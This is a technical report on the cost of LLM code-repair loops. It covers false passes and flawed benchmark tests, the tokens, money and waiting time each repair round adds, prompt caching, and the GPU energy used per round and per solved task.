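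*SWE-ABS* found a larger problem, with new tests rejecting 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (19.8%) from the 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5 write tests for code that the existing tests did not reach. It also created plausible but faulty versions of the human fix and wrote tests to catch them. The top-ranked agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which put it in fifth place, and the best score under the new tests was 65.4%. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main case but missed others.

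The measured rate depends heavily on how thorough the added tests are. UTBoost, an earlier method for adding tests, rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. The rate also depends on whether the added tests are fair. Yu and colleagues found that the first version of their tests required details specific to the human fix in 53 of the 500 tasks, and they corrected those tests before calculating the rate. If some unfair tests remain, the 19.8% figure is too high.

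False passes seem to be rarer when a model repairs a small bug in an otherwise correct program. In *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, reviewers rejected only 4 of 216 repaired programs that had passed the tests, or 1.9%. The paper suggests that a model that changes little has few chances to introduce a mistake. It also cites a rate of 6.5% in a sample of 101 LiveCodeBench programs. All these audits measure the share of passing programs that are wrong. This can differ widely from the share of wrong programs that pass, which is the 5% in the earlier calculation.

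### Tests that reject correct code

Faulty tests can also cause a correct program to fail. Emami, Weigell and colleagues (2026), in *Green Code or Costly Code?*, found defective tests in 122 of the 1,000 problems in EffiBench, a benchmark for efficient code whose tests came from GPT-3.5 Turbo. They found the defects by running the benchmark's human-written solutions. Some tests had a wrong expected value, and others required a particular order where any order was acceptable. Some compared objects' memory addresses instead of their contents, and a few problems had no working tests. Once the tests were repaired, all 1,000 human solutions passed. But this check mainly finds tests that reject correct code, so tests too weak to catch wrong code can remain.

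OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 often failed, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the description did not mention. For example, one test imported a function called `get_annotation`, so solutions that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description had left out. These figures do not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that o3 had done badly on.

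OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. Overly strict tests are again one of the main causes, but others are too weak. Weak tests were the main problem in 4.1% of all tasks according to a review with AI agents, and in 9.4% according to software engineers.

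If a repair loop uses a test that rejects correct code, the model either uses up its retries or changes a correct program to match the faulty test.

### False passes in the cost of a solution

A false pass uses tokens, time and energy without solving the task. The average resources used per solved task should therefore include the resources spent on false passes but count only the tasks actually solved. In the energy example from the first section, a repair round used 9,000 joules and appeared to solve ten more tasks, at 900 joules each. If four of the ten were false passes, the round used 1,500 joules for each task it actually solved.

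Stricter tests count correct solutions more accurately, but they don't necessarily produce more of them. Wu and colleagues give the example of Opad, an older tool that checks repaired programs for crashes and memory errors. It rejected 321 of 427 wrong patches, but building it into a repair system led to only one more correct repair.

In the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, Sonnet's repair loop appeared to solve 22 more tasks according to model-written tests, but the net gain was five. Each additional solution therefore took 4.4 times as many resources as it appeared to.

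## What does each extra round cost in tokens, money and time?

A repair round usually costs more than the first attempt because its prompt is longer. The cost of a whole loop depends mainly on how many tasks the model never solves, since those go through every round, and on how much the model reasons before it writes. Prompt caching makes repeated input much cheaper, but it doesn't reduce the output, which accounts for most of the bill and most of the waiting time on short tasks.

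### Input tokens from round to round

Suppose that the task description has p tokens, every program has c tokens, every error message has e tokens, and the loop makes r repair rounds after the first attempt. The first prompt contains only the task. A loop like Arimbur's, which resends only the latest attempt, then reads p + c + e tokens in every repair round. The total input is

`p + r(p + c + e)`

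If the loop keeps the whole conversation, the prompt for round 1 contains one failed program and one error, the prompt for round 2 contains two of each, and round i reads p + i(c + e) tokens. The numbers from 1 to r add up to r(r + 1)/2, so the total input is

`(r + 1)p + (c + e) * r(r + 1)/2`

The first total grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the second grows with the square of that number because each new prompt repeats everything before it. The table shows both totals for a 500-token task, 400-token programs and 300-token error messages.

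| Repair rounds | Input tokens, last attempt only | Input tokens, whole history | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,700 | 1,700 | 800 |
| 2 | 2,900 | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| 4 | 5,300 | 9,500 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 12,500 | 44,000 | 4,400 |

The amount of output is the same in both cases, since the model writes one program per call. After ten rounds, the number that Kiecker and colleagues allowed, sending the whole history takes 3.5 times as much input. That is a lot of extra input for something that did not improve the recovery rate in *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures*.

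Error messages can also be much longer than 300 tokens. With a 3,000-token build log after every failure, four repair rounds would take 16,100 input tokens if each prompt included only the last attempt, and 36,500 if it included the whole history. Trimming the log to the relevant lines may save more tokens than removing a round.

### Most repair calls go to tasks the model never solves

Arimbur lists how many HumanEval problems each model solved in each round, which is enough to count the repair calls.

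| Repair round | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | All seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 calls, 10 fixes | 22 calls, 15 fixes | 229 calls, 78 fixes |
| 2 | 44 calls, 4 fixes | 7 calls, 0 fixes | 151 calls, 21 fixes |
| 3 | 40 calls, 1 fix | 7 calls, 1 fix | 130 calls, 16 fixes |
| 4 | 39 calls, 1 fix | 6 calls, 0 fixes | 114 calls, 4 fixes |
| Total | 177 calls, 16 fixes | 42 calls, 16 fixes | 624 calls, 119 fixes |

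Llama needed more than four times as many repair calls as Flash to fix the same number of problems. It made 5.4 calls per fix in the first repair round and 39 in the fourth. Of its 177 repair calls, 152 went to the 38 problems it never solved, at four calls each. Flash left only six problems unsolved, but they took 24 of its 42 repair calls.

Across all seven models, 71% of repair calls went to problems that the model never solved. Repair calls per fix rose from 2.9 in the first round to 7.2, 8.1 and finally 28.5 in later rounds.

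Some of these calls were unavoidable, because the loop had to try all 38 failed problems to find the 16 that Llama could repair. With two repair rounds instead of four, Llama would have made 98 repair calls and fixed 14 problems. The last two rounds took another 79 calls and fixed only two more.

### Reasoning in the bill

In Arimbur's HumanEval run, Gemini 2.5 Pro used 162,000 tokens, or about 994,000 counting hidden reasoning. Flash used 121,000, or about 489,000 counting hidden reasoning. Including first attempts, Pro made 275 calls and Flash made 206, so hidden reasoning averaged about 3,000 tokens per call for Pro and 1,800 for Flash, for programs only a few lines long.

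Google charges for reasoning at the output price, which in October 2026 was $2.50 per million tokens for Flash and $10 for Pro. At those prices, the hidden reasoning cost about $0.92 for Flash and $8.32 for Pro. Arimbur does not divide the visible tokens into input and output, but even if all were output, they would have added $0.30 for Flash and $1.62 for Pro. Reasoning therefore made up at least three-quarters of Flash's bill and more than four-fifths of Pro's. Each solved problem cost less than 1 cent with Flash and about 6 to 7 cents with Pro, which also solved ten fewer problems.

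Reasoning can also add to the input of later calls. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, most recent Claude models keep earlier reasoning in the conversation by default, and it counts as input when a later call reads it from the cache. In the four-repair example, 3,000 tokens of reasoning per call would raise output from 2,000 to 17,000 tokens. If the loop kept the reasoning along with the rest of the history, input would rise from 9,500 to 39,500 tokens. A loop that resends only the last program and its error avoids this increase in input.

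### Cents per correct program

In *Evaluating the Energy-Efficiency of the Code Generated by LLMs*, Islam, Jonnala and colleagues (2025) recorded the resources used to produce a correct program when models can retry many times. They gave 20 models 878 problems from EffiBench, leaving out 122 defective ones. Each model had up to 25 attempts per problem, and every retry included the last wrong program and its error message.

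The next table shows seven of the models. The last column, which is not from the study, adds the attempts spent on problems the model never solved, assuming each took all 25 attempts.

| Model | Solved at first attempt (%) | Solved within 25 attempts (%) | Attempts per correct program | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost (cents) | Attempts, unsolved problems included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
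| DeepSeek v3 | 83.6 | 91.1 | 1.4 | 1,412 | 401 | 0.163 | 3.9 |
| GPT-4o | 78.4 | 92.0 | 1.8 | 2,275 | 601 | 0.585 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80.5 | 89.7 | 1.5 | 1,526 | 364 | 0.023 | 4.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.9 | 89.7 | 1.5 | 1,598 | 763 | 1.623 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 56.2 | 89.3 | 2.1 | 2,259 | 604 | 2.036 | 5.1 |
| Codestral-Mamba 7B | 43.5 | 62.4 | 7.5 | 11,685 | 1,414 | 0.478 | 22.6 |
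| Nova-Micro | 33.7 | 51.4 | 2.6 | 3,875 | 603 | 0.011 | 26.2 |

The published averages must leave out the unsolved problems. Amazon's Nova-Micro failed almost half of the problems, and 25 attempts on each of those would alone raise its average above 12 attempts, but the study reports 2.6. The formula in the appendix also counts tokens only up to the first success.

Leaving out the cost of failed attempts changes which model appears cheapest. In the published figures, a correct program from Nova-Micro costs about half as much as one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. If failed attempts cost about as much as successful ones, including them raises the cost per correct program to about 0.11 cents for Nova-Micro and about 0.07 cents for Flash. Flash also solves far more of the problems.

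A few hard problems account for much of the cost of a loop, and the late attempts were poor value even for a strong model. Attempts 11 to 25 raised GPT-4o's pass rate from 89.7% to 92.0%, or about 20 problems, and took more than 1,000 calls. On the 298 problems that all 20 models eventually solved, GPT-4o averaged 1.01 attempts and 0.18 cents per problem.

The differences between vendors are less reliable, because Islam and colleagues paid discounted batch prices for the OpenAI, Google and Amazon models but full price for Claude. At half price, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have cost about 0.8 cents per correct program, much closer to GPT-4o. All of these models are old, so the amounts are a poor guide to what a repair loop costs with a model from late 2026.

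### What prompt caching saves

The table gives prices in dollars per million tokens from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI's *Flagship models* for October to December 2026. A cache write is the charge for reading a piece of text and storing the result, and a cache read is the charge for reusing that result.

| Model | Input | Output | Cache write | Cache read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 40.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 |
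| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 5.00 | 0.20 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 8.00 | 40.00 | 10.00 | 0.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 2.50 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.75 | 3.75 | storage at 0.50 per hour | 0.075 |

For all five models, output costs five times as much as new input. Anthropic and OpenAI charge 25% extra to store input for reuse, and reading stored input costs 2.5% to 10% of the normal input price, depending on the model. The price of reading stored input has fallen faster than the price of new input. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it cut the price of reused context but didn't change its base prices (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

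Storing text saves money if the loop uses it even once more. When reading stored text costs 10% of the normal price, OpenAI calculates that using the same text in two requests costs 1.35 times the normal price of processing it once, instead of 2 times. Using it in ten requests costs 2.15 times that price, instead of 10 times.

On short tasks, caching can make sending the whole history as cheap as sending only the last attempt. In the four-repair example with Claude Opus 5.5, the first prompt has 500 tokens, just below Anthropic's 512-token minimum for caching, so it is billed at the normal price. The second prompt, with 1,200 tokens, is long enough to cache. For each later prompt, the provider reads the previous one from the cache and processes 700 new tokens. The 9,500 input tokens then cost 2.0 cents, the price of about 4,900 uncached tokens, instead of 3.8 cents. Sending only the last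 attempt costs 2.1 cents for input. Caching doesn't help there because the prompts share only the 500-token task at the start, which is too short to cache. The output costs 4 cents in every case, and 3,000 tokens of reasoning per call would add another 30 cents.

Caching saves more when the task comes with a lot of source code. With a 20,000-token task and the same programs and errors, four repair rounds with the whole history use 107,000 input tokens. At Opus 5.5's price, these cost 43 cents without caching and 13 cents with it, or 69% less. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) found similar savings of 41 to 80% when it tested four flagship models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on long agent tasks.

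Storing the first prompt can lose a little money, since most tasks may pass on the first attempt. Storing it adds 25% to the price of that prompt, and reading it back later saves about 95%. In a loop with one repair round, storing it therefore saves money only if more than about a quarter of tasks need that round. Llama 3.1 8B, which failed a third of the HumanEval problems at first, would be above that threshold, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which failed 13%, would be below it. Instructions shared by all tasks are worth storing whatever the failure rate.

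Several ordinary design choices make the cache useless:

- A change near the start of the prompt, such as a new timestamp, means that nothing after it matches. Summarising or shortening the history has the same effect, according to OpenAI.
- Handing a failed program to a stronger model means paying for the whole prompt again. Each model has its own cache, as Anthropic's *prompt caching* page for its coding agent Claude Code explains. With many models, so does each level of reasoning effort.
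- A slow test run can outlast the cache. Anthropic keeps an entry for five minutes by default, counted from the start of the request, so a four-minute answer leaves about one minute for the tests. Keeping it for an hour raises the write price to twice that of normal input. OpenAI's newer models keep entries for at least 30 minutes.

A fresh start loses the cached history but can still reuse the task description if it is long enough.

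### Waiting time

The rounds of a repair loop have to run one after another because each repair depends on the results of the previous test run. In each round, the user waits for the model to read the prompt and write its answer, and then for the tests to run. Setting up an environment for the code adds time before the first test run.

On short tasks, the model's writing is usually the slowest part of a round. Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, produces 52.8 tokens per second, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. At that speed, a 400-token program takes about 8 seconds to write, or 64 seconds if the model first produces 3,000 tokens of reasoning. Writing a first attempt and four repairs of the same length would take 38 seconds without reasoning and more than five minutes with it.

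Caching shortens only the time before the first token appears. Anthropic's *Prompt caching with Claude*, published when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the company's best model, gives an example of a ten-turn conversation with long instructions in which this wait fell from about 10 seconds to 2.5. The wait fell less, by 13 to 31%, in the agent tasks in *Don't Break the Cache*. Saving a few seconds per call makes little difference if the model then reasons for a minute.

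Users can pay for faster writing instead. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* offers Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 at up to 2.5 times the speed for twice the price. They can also pay less by waiting longer. OpenAI takes 40% off the price of some requests if it has eight hours to complete them, but a first attempt and four repair rounds could take 40 hours. Islam and colleagues used batch processing where they could, collecting the failed problems after each attempt and submitting them together. That works for a large set of tasks when nobody is waiting for any single answer.

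How much time the tests add depends on the project. In the study by Islam and colleagues, the correct programs for the 298 shared problems ran for between 76 and 148 milliseconds on average, which is negligible next to the model call. A program stuck in an endless loop runs until it reaches the time limit, which was 15 seconds per test in Arimbur's set-up. On real Java projects, compiling, testing and recording can take longer than the model calls, as they did for DynaFix.

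The environment also costs money if it is rented. OpenAI charges 3 cents for 20 minutes in a container (a type of sandbox) with 1 GB of memory, and 48 cents for one with 16 GB. The minimum charge is for five minutes, which comes to 0.75 cents or 12 cents. The tokens for the four-repair example cost about 3 cents with GPT-6.2 Sol if the loop sends only the last attempt and the model does no reasoning, so even at the minimum charge, a 16 GB container would cost about four times as much as the tokens. Opening a new container for each of the example's five test runs would incur the minimum charge five times.

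Resampling avoids most of the waiting because the programs do not depend on one another. Five calls to Claude Opus 5 with 3,000 tokens of reasoning each would take about 64 seconds in parallel, instead of more than five minutes in a repair loop that uses all its rounds. But the user pays for all five, even if the first one passes. Arimbur's repair loop made an average of 2.1 calls per HumanEval problem with Llama 3.1 8B and 1.3 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, so most users of a loop wait for only one or two calls. Drawing samples one at a time and stopping at the first success saves the same money as a loop but is slower than drawing them in parallel.

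Parallel samples can share a cached prompt, but not if they all start at once. With Anthropic's models, a cache entry becomes available only once the first response has begun. If a program sends one request, waits for its first token and then sends the other four, the bill covers one cache write and four cache reads. For the 20,000-token task on Opus 5.5, this cuts the input cost from 40 cents to about 12.

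## How do extra model calls turn into energy use?

In a repair round on a short task, most of the energy goes into writing the new program, and only a few percent into reading the old program and its error. Reading takes a larger share when the prompt contains tens of thousands of tokens of source code. With a model of about 7 billion parameters, a round that writes 400 tokens uses roughly 700 joules on one common type of hardware. Other hardware, or a different number of simultaneous requests, can change that figure several-fold.

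### Why writing takes more energy than reading

To process a token, a graphics chip has to fetch the model's parameters from memory. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 GB. During prefill, the chip fetches a parameter once and applies it to a large block of input tokens in parallel. During decoding, it has to fetch all 16 GB again for every output token, because it must finish one token before starting the next. Its arithmetic units spend much of the decoding time waiting for data from memory.

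A chip draws more power when it is busy than when it is waiting. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, ran Llama 3.1 8B with 2,048-token prompts on an NVIDIA H200, a graphics card for data centres. The card drew about 559 watts when the model wrote a single token, so that nearly all the work was prefill, and 273 watts when it wrote 128. But prefill takes little time, so it can use less energy overall despite drawing more power. When the model wrote 512 tokens, generating the tokens after the first used 91% of the energy.

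Token prices reflect little of this difference. For the current models priced in the previous section, output tokens cost five times as much as new input tokens, while the ratios of output to input energy measured so far range from about 40 to 850. The share of a bill that goes to input tokens therefore overstates the share of energy used to read prompts.

### One repair round in joules

If every token of a kind took the same energy, a repair round would take

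`E = e_in * T_in + e_out * T_out`

where T_in and T_out are the numbers of input and output tokens, and e_in and e_out the energy per token of each kind.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs*, measured e_out at 1.72 J on an NVIDIA A100, an older data-centre card, after subtracting its idle power. They don't name the model, but their other results suggest it had about 7 billion parameters. The total energy for 256 output tokens stayed within 2% of about 440 J when the prompt grew from 16 to 2,048 tokens, so e_in was probably no more than about 0.01 J.

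A repair round from the earlier example has 1,200 input tokens (task, failed program and error) and 400 output tokens:

`E = 0.01 * 1,200 + 1.72 * 400 = 12 + 688 = 700 J`

Writing the program takes about 690 J, or 0.19 watt-hours, enough to run a 10-watt bulb for just over a minute. If the model first writes 3,000 tokens of reasoning, the total rises to about 5,900 J, or 1.6 watt-hours.

By the same formula, sending the whole history instead of only the last attempt would add 31,500 input tokens over ten rounds but raise the loop's energy use by only about 4%. Shortening the model's reasoning would save far more energy than leaving out the history.

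The value of e_out depends heavily on the set-up. CodeLlama 7B used 5.24 J per output token on an NVIDIA A10 in *Towards Green AI*, but about 2.75 J on a larger A100 with different software in *Green AI* (Alizadeh, Saurabh and Castor, 2026). Both figures include the small amount of energy used to process short prompts.

### Longer contexts and longer answers

The formula treats every output token alike, but a token takes more energy when more text comes before it. This is because the model reads the stored results for all earlier tokens each time it writes a new one.

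*Towards Green AI* tested ten code models with 3 to 7 billion parameters and found that energy per token at the start of decoding was higher after prompts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens than after prompts of about 150. The increase ranged from 1.3% for a small Phi-4 model to 51.8% for CodeLlama 7B, although another passage in the paper gives CodeLlama's figure as 48.8%. The increases probably differ because some models store their context more compactly than others.

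Long answers also raise the energy used per token. In answers of up to 2,000 tokens, the last token took as much as 20% more energy than the first. When Vellaisamy and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B write 8,192 tokens, it used an average of 2.36 J per token, compared with 0.55 J when it wrote 128. A model that reasons at length before each repair may therefore use more energy than estimated with a fixed value of e_out.

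### How much does a long prompt matter?

When a repair loop resends a large part of a codebase, the model can process far more input tokens than it generates. Recent studies differ on how much energy it takes to process that input.

*The Cost of Context* tested two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on an A100 GPU, one request at a time. With vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, one output token took as much energy as about 850 input tokens when the prompt was short and 750 when it had 112,000 tokens. With less efficient software, the ratio was only 150 to 230, because processing the input (prefill) took up to nine times as much energy. *The Cost of Context* concludes that an input token uses negligible energy compared with an output token, even when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens.

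Krupp, Calatrava-Nicolas and colleagues (2026), in *The Real Cost of Context*, reach the opposite conclusion. They gave Mistral Small, a model with 119 billion parameters of which it uses 6 billion for each token, prompts of 10,000 to 200,000 tokens and had it write 500 to 2,000. On two H200 cards handling one request at a time, their results fit this formula, converted here to joules:

`E = 276 + 0.0125*I + 0.00000036*I^2 + 2.04*O + 0.000031*I*O`

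I is the number of input tokens and O is the number of output tokens. The squared term is there because the model compares every input token with the others, so reading a prompt twice as long takes more than twice the energy. The last term is the extra energy that a long context adds to each output token.

Alizadeh and colleagues tested code completion with contexts of up to 32,000 tokens and estimated that an output token takes as much energy as 121 input tokens.

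The next table shows the percentage of energy that goes into reading the prompt, based on all three results, for a repair round in which the model writes 400 tokens. The percentages exclude the fixed 276 J in the formula. The shortest prompt is outside the range that Krupp and colleagues tested.

| Prompt | *The Cost of Context* | Alizadeh and colleagues | Krupp and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
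| 1,200 tokens (short task) | less than 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 20,700 tokens (with some source code) | 6 | 30 | 28 |
| 100,700 tokens (with a lot of source code) | 25 | – | 70 |

The disagreement hardly matters on short tasks. But when the prompt includes a lot of source code, processing the prompt takes a substantial share of the energy, even by the figures in *The Cost of Context*. Although each input token may use negligible energy, the prompt has about 250 times as many tokens as the answer.

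Caching may explain part of the remaining gap. Krupp and colleagues began every prompt with a random number so that the software could not reuse stored results. *The Cost of Context* used repeated text and a warm-up run, and describes no such precaution. Its main result would be hard to achieve without some reuse, because the A100 read 112,000 tokens in 3.54 seconds, while the arithmetic should take about 15 seconds even at the card's top theoretical speed. The higher estimates are therefore more plausible for text the model has not processed before.

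Processing several requests at once greatly reduces the energy used per output token, but it saves little on long prompts, which already keep the chip busy. Figures from Vellaisamy and colleagues for 16 simultaneous requests with 2,048-token prompts imply that an output token took about as much energy as 40 input tokens. At that ratio, sending the whole history for ten rounds would add about 17% to the loop's energy use, instead of 4%.

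### Prompt caching saves only part of the energy

Wang and colleagues found that prefill time depends on the number of uncached tokens, so prompt caching shortens it. But the chip must still read the stored context for every token it generates.

The formula from Krupp and colleagues gives about 410 J for reading and 1,070 J for writing in the 20,700-token round above. Caching the first 20,000 tokens could save nearly 400 J, or about a quarter of the total, but not the roughly 260 J that the long context adds to the writing. A 95% discount on cached input therefore does not mean the call uses 95% less energy.

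Coding agents show the same limit on a larger scale. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) estimates the energy Llama 3.1 8B would use to handle a typical request to GitHub's Copilot agent, with 68,000 tokens of context and 247 of output. Reading the stored context during decoding would take 13.3 times as much energy as in an ordinary request, with or without prompt caching.

Caching doesn't remove all the preparatory work either. In the software that *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (2026) describes, the main processor has to split the whole conversation into tokens again before it can look anything up in the cache. Some applications hardly benefit from caching because they rearrange or rebuild the prompt at every turn, which reduces reuse to 1% or less, according to *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026).

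An agent's estimated energy use therefore depends on the energy assumed for each cached token. In the software-engineering sessions analysed in *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026), 94.75% of all tokens were cache reads and only 0.36% were output, or about 260 cached tokens for every output token. If reading a cached token took as much energy as processing a new input token (0.0125 J), the cache reads would use more energy than writing the output, at 2.04 J per token. If cached tokens took no energy, the estimate would be less than half as high.

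### Batching and model design

When a server batches requests, meaning it handles several together, it fetches the model's parameters once for the whole group. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) shows that energy per token fell with larger batches for four models on NVIDIA's B200 card.

Batching saves less energy per token when contexts are longer, because the server has to read each request's context separately. Vellaisamy and colleagues compared batches of 16 with single requests, using Llama 3.2 1B and 512 tokens of output. Batching cut the energy per token by a factor of 11.2 with 512-token prompts, but by only 3.7 with 4,096-token prompts. The rounds of one repair loop have to run in sequence, but a server can batch them with other users' requests. A developer running a loop alone on a local machine doesn't get this saving.

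A smaller model usually takes less energy per token, but it can use more energy overall. Alizadeh and colleagues tested 24 code models on 340 Python tasks that required filling in missing code. The table shows five of the models, each with 16-bit parameters.

| Model | Energy per output token (J) | Energy for all tasks (Wh) | Tasks passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 0.74 | 48.5 | 5.8 |
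| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 1.04 | 16.6 | 57.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 1.58 | 31.0 | 73.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 3.10 | 31.2 | 88.2 |
| Granite Code 20B | 7.75 | 166.9 | 64.2 |

DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B used less than a quarter as much energy per token as Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, but more energy in total because it wrote more than six times as many tokens. It also passed far fewer tasks. Storing a model's parameters with fewer bits also saves energy. In a statistical model of results in three programming languages, an average 4-bit model used about 41 Wh for one language's tasks, and a 16-bit model used about 22 Wh more.

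DeepSeek-Coder-V2 uses little energy per token for its size because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Such a model can still use more energy than an ordinary model with about as many parameters as it uses per token. OLMoE, for example, uses about 1.3 billion of its 6.9 billion parameters at a time. On a small edge device, *Does Mixture-of-Experts Actually Help Inference on Consumer and Edge Hardware?* (2026) measured about 2.1 times as much energy per token for OLMoE as for Llama 3.2 1B, an ordinary model.

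Vellaisamy and colleagues compared the same two models on an H200 with ten output tokens per request. OLMoE used 9.2 times as much energy as the other model with a single 512-token prompt and 1.6 times as much with a batch of 16 longer prompts. Mixture-of-experts models like OLMoE need many simultaneous requests to use their hardware well, so a repair loop on a private machine may get little benefit from the design.

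### Stopping the model once the code is finished

Some models keep generating text after they have finished the program, adding examples, tests, alternative versions or blank space that software then discards. *Towards Green AI* calls this "babbling" and found it in three of the ten models it tested.

A simple remedy is to stop the model as soon as its code passes all the tests. Each time the model finishes a line, the software checks whether the code so far is valid Python and, if it is, runs the tests. This cut energy use by 44 to 89% in five of six trials, with little change in accuracy. The largest saving was for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B with a 1,000-token limit, from 5,338 to 597 J per program. In the sixth trial, the checks used more energy than they saved, and the total rose by 6%.

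*Babbling Suppression* (Solovyeva and Castor, 2026) repeated the experiment with ten models on two Python and two Java benchmarks. Energy use fell in 29 of the 40 model-benchmark combinations, by up to 65% in Python and 62% in Java. Models that already stopped on time saved no energy. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B wrote only 47 tokens per MBPP program, and the checks raised its energy use by 18%.

The method also failed to save energy for most models on hard problems. On a Java version of APPS, where the models solved at most 20% of the tasks, eight of the ten used slightly more energy with the checks than without. The software stops the output only when a program passes the checks, so a call that produces a wrong program continues to its usual end. In a repair loop, the method can therefore shorten the call that solves the task but none of the failed calls before it. Shortening a failed call would require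 a different stopping rule, such as ending the output once the requested function is complete.

Reasoning tokens are harder to cut because they can improve the answer. Vellaisamy and colleagues raised Qwen3 8B's reasoning limit from 64 to 1,024 tokens on a set of mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 26% to 69%, and energy per problem rose more than sevenfold, from 317 to 2,351 J on an H100 card. On easier science questions, accuracy rose only from 90% to 94%, while energy use roughly quadrupled.

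### How researchers measure the energy

NVIDIA's cards report their own power draw. In a typical experiment, a script records the power of the idle card, then reads the power about ten times a second while the model runs. It multiplies each reading by the time between readings and adds up the results to get the energy used. It may then subtract the energy the idle card would have used over the same period.

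Ten readings a second are too few to follow individual tokens. CodeLlama 7B took 0.036 seconds per token on an A10, so it generated almost three tokens between readings. Figures for a short prefill or a single token are therefore rough, though averaging over many problems helps. On newer cards, the reported power is already a one-second average. Vellaisamy and colleagues instead read the card's cumulative energy counter before and after each run and took the difference.

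Subtracting idle power can greatly change the energy estimate. Vellaisamy and colleagues included it, and estimated that the power a card draws to keep a model loaded made up about half of the energy in a typical run. Wang and colleagues subtracted it, as did Alizadeh and colleagues, so their figures show the extra energy of a call on a machine that would be running anyway. For a machine switched on for the task, figures that include idle power are more suitable.

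Main processors have their own energy counters, but reading them usually requires administrator access, which neither Alizadeh and colleagues nor Solovyeva and Castor had. The counters also update too slowly to measure very short bursts of work, such as a check between two tokens.

### Estimates for closed models

Nobody outside the company can measure a closed model this way, so researchers estimate its energy use from what they can observe. EcoLogits, a tool that Krupp and colleagues discuss, estimates the energy used by the graphics cards from the number of output tokens, the number of parameters in use and an assumed batch size. It leaves out the length of the prompt. This omission matters little for a short function, but for a large codebase the estimate could miss much of the energy.

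Krupp and colleagues estimated energy use from response times instead. They sent prompts of different lengths to Mistral's own service, subtracted the network delay and worked out how the remaining time depended on input and output. They then found the closest match among 15 set-ups of the same model on their own hardware and used that set-up's energy formula.

The best-matching set-up used two H200 cards and handled one request at a time. A commercial service probably handles many requests together, perhaps on faster hardware, so the true energy per request may be much lower. Krupp and colleagues warn that set-ups with similar response times can draw different amounts of power. Their method also requires running the model, or a similar one, locally, so a close match isn't possible for most of the leading models.

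### What the figures leave out

Most of the figures above cover only the graphics card and exclude the main processor, memory, cooling and the spare machines a provider keeps ready for busy periods. Data centres express cooling and other overheads as power usage effectiveness, the energy use of the whole building divided by that of its computers. At a value of 1.2, the 700 J repair round would become 840 J, still without the processor and memory. The studies also leave out the energy used to manufacture the hardware.

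For repair loops, the most important omission may be the energy used to run the tests. Solovyeva and Castor report that each check took 0.13 to 0.20 seconds, with about three checks per program. If the processor drew 100 watts, the checks for one program would use about 40 to 60 J, which is small compared with a 700 J round. But compiling and testing a large project for five minutes at the same power would use 30,000 J, as much as about 43 such rounds.

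The graphics card also draws power while it waits for the tests. Alizadeh and colleagues measured about 47 watts for an idle A100. If a program hangs until it reaches a 15-second time limit, a card reserved for the loop uses about 700 J while waiting, as much as the repair round itself. On a shared server, the card can work on other requests while the tests run.

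## How much energy do whole repair loops use for each solved task?

Measured energy use per solved task ranges from about 2,000 J for a correct short program to more than 5 million J for a fixed bug in a real codebase. Much of that range comes from how often the system fails, because the energy used in failed runs is divided among the tasks it solves. Retrying with a small model can use less energy than one call to a large model, but only if the small model can solve a good share of the tasks.

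### Average and marginal energy

Let E_i be the energy a loop uses in round i, and S_i the number of tasks it solves for the first time in that round. Round 0 is the first attempt.

`average energy per solved task = (E_0 + ... + E_r) / (S_0 + ... + S_r)`

`marginal energy of round r = E_r / S_r`

Marginal energy is the energy the latest round uses for each additional task it solves, so it is the figure to use when deciding whether to allow that round.

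The table applies both formulas to Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval in Arimbur's experiment. The counts of calls and solutions come from the experiment, but the energy figures are based on 700 J per call, the earlier estimate for a model of about this size.

| Round | Calls | Newly solved | Average (J) | Marginal (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 164 | 110 | 1,044 | 1,044 |
| 1 | 54 | 10 | 1,272 | 3,780 |
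| 2 | 44 | 4 | 1,479 | 7,700 |
| 3 | 40 | 1 | 1,691 | 28,000 |
| 4 | 39 | 1 | 1,894 | 27,300 |

The average energy per solved task less than doubles over the four rounds because it includes 110 low-energy solutions from the first attempt. The marginal energy, which is the energy used for each additional solved task, rises to 26 times its starting value. The last two marginal figures each depend on a single repaired problem, so one more success in either round would have halved that round's figure.

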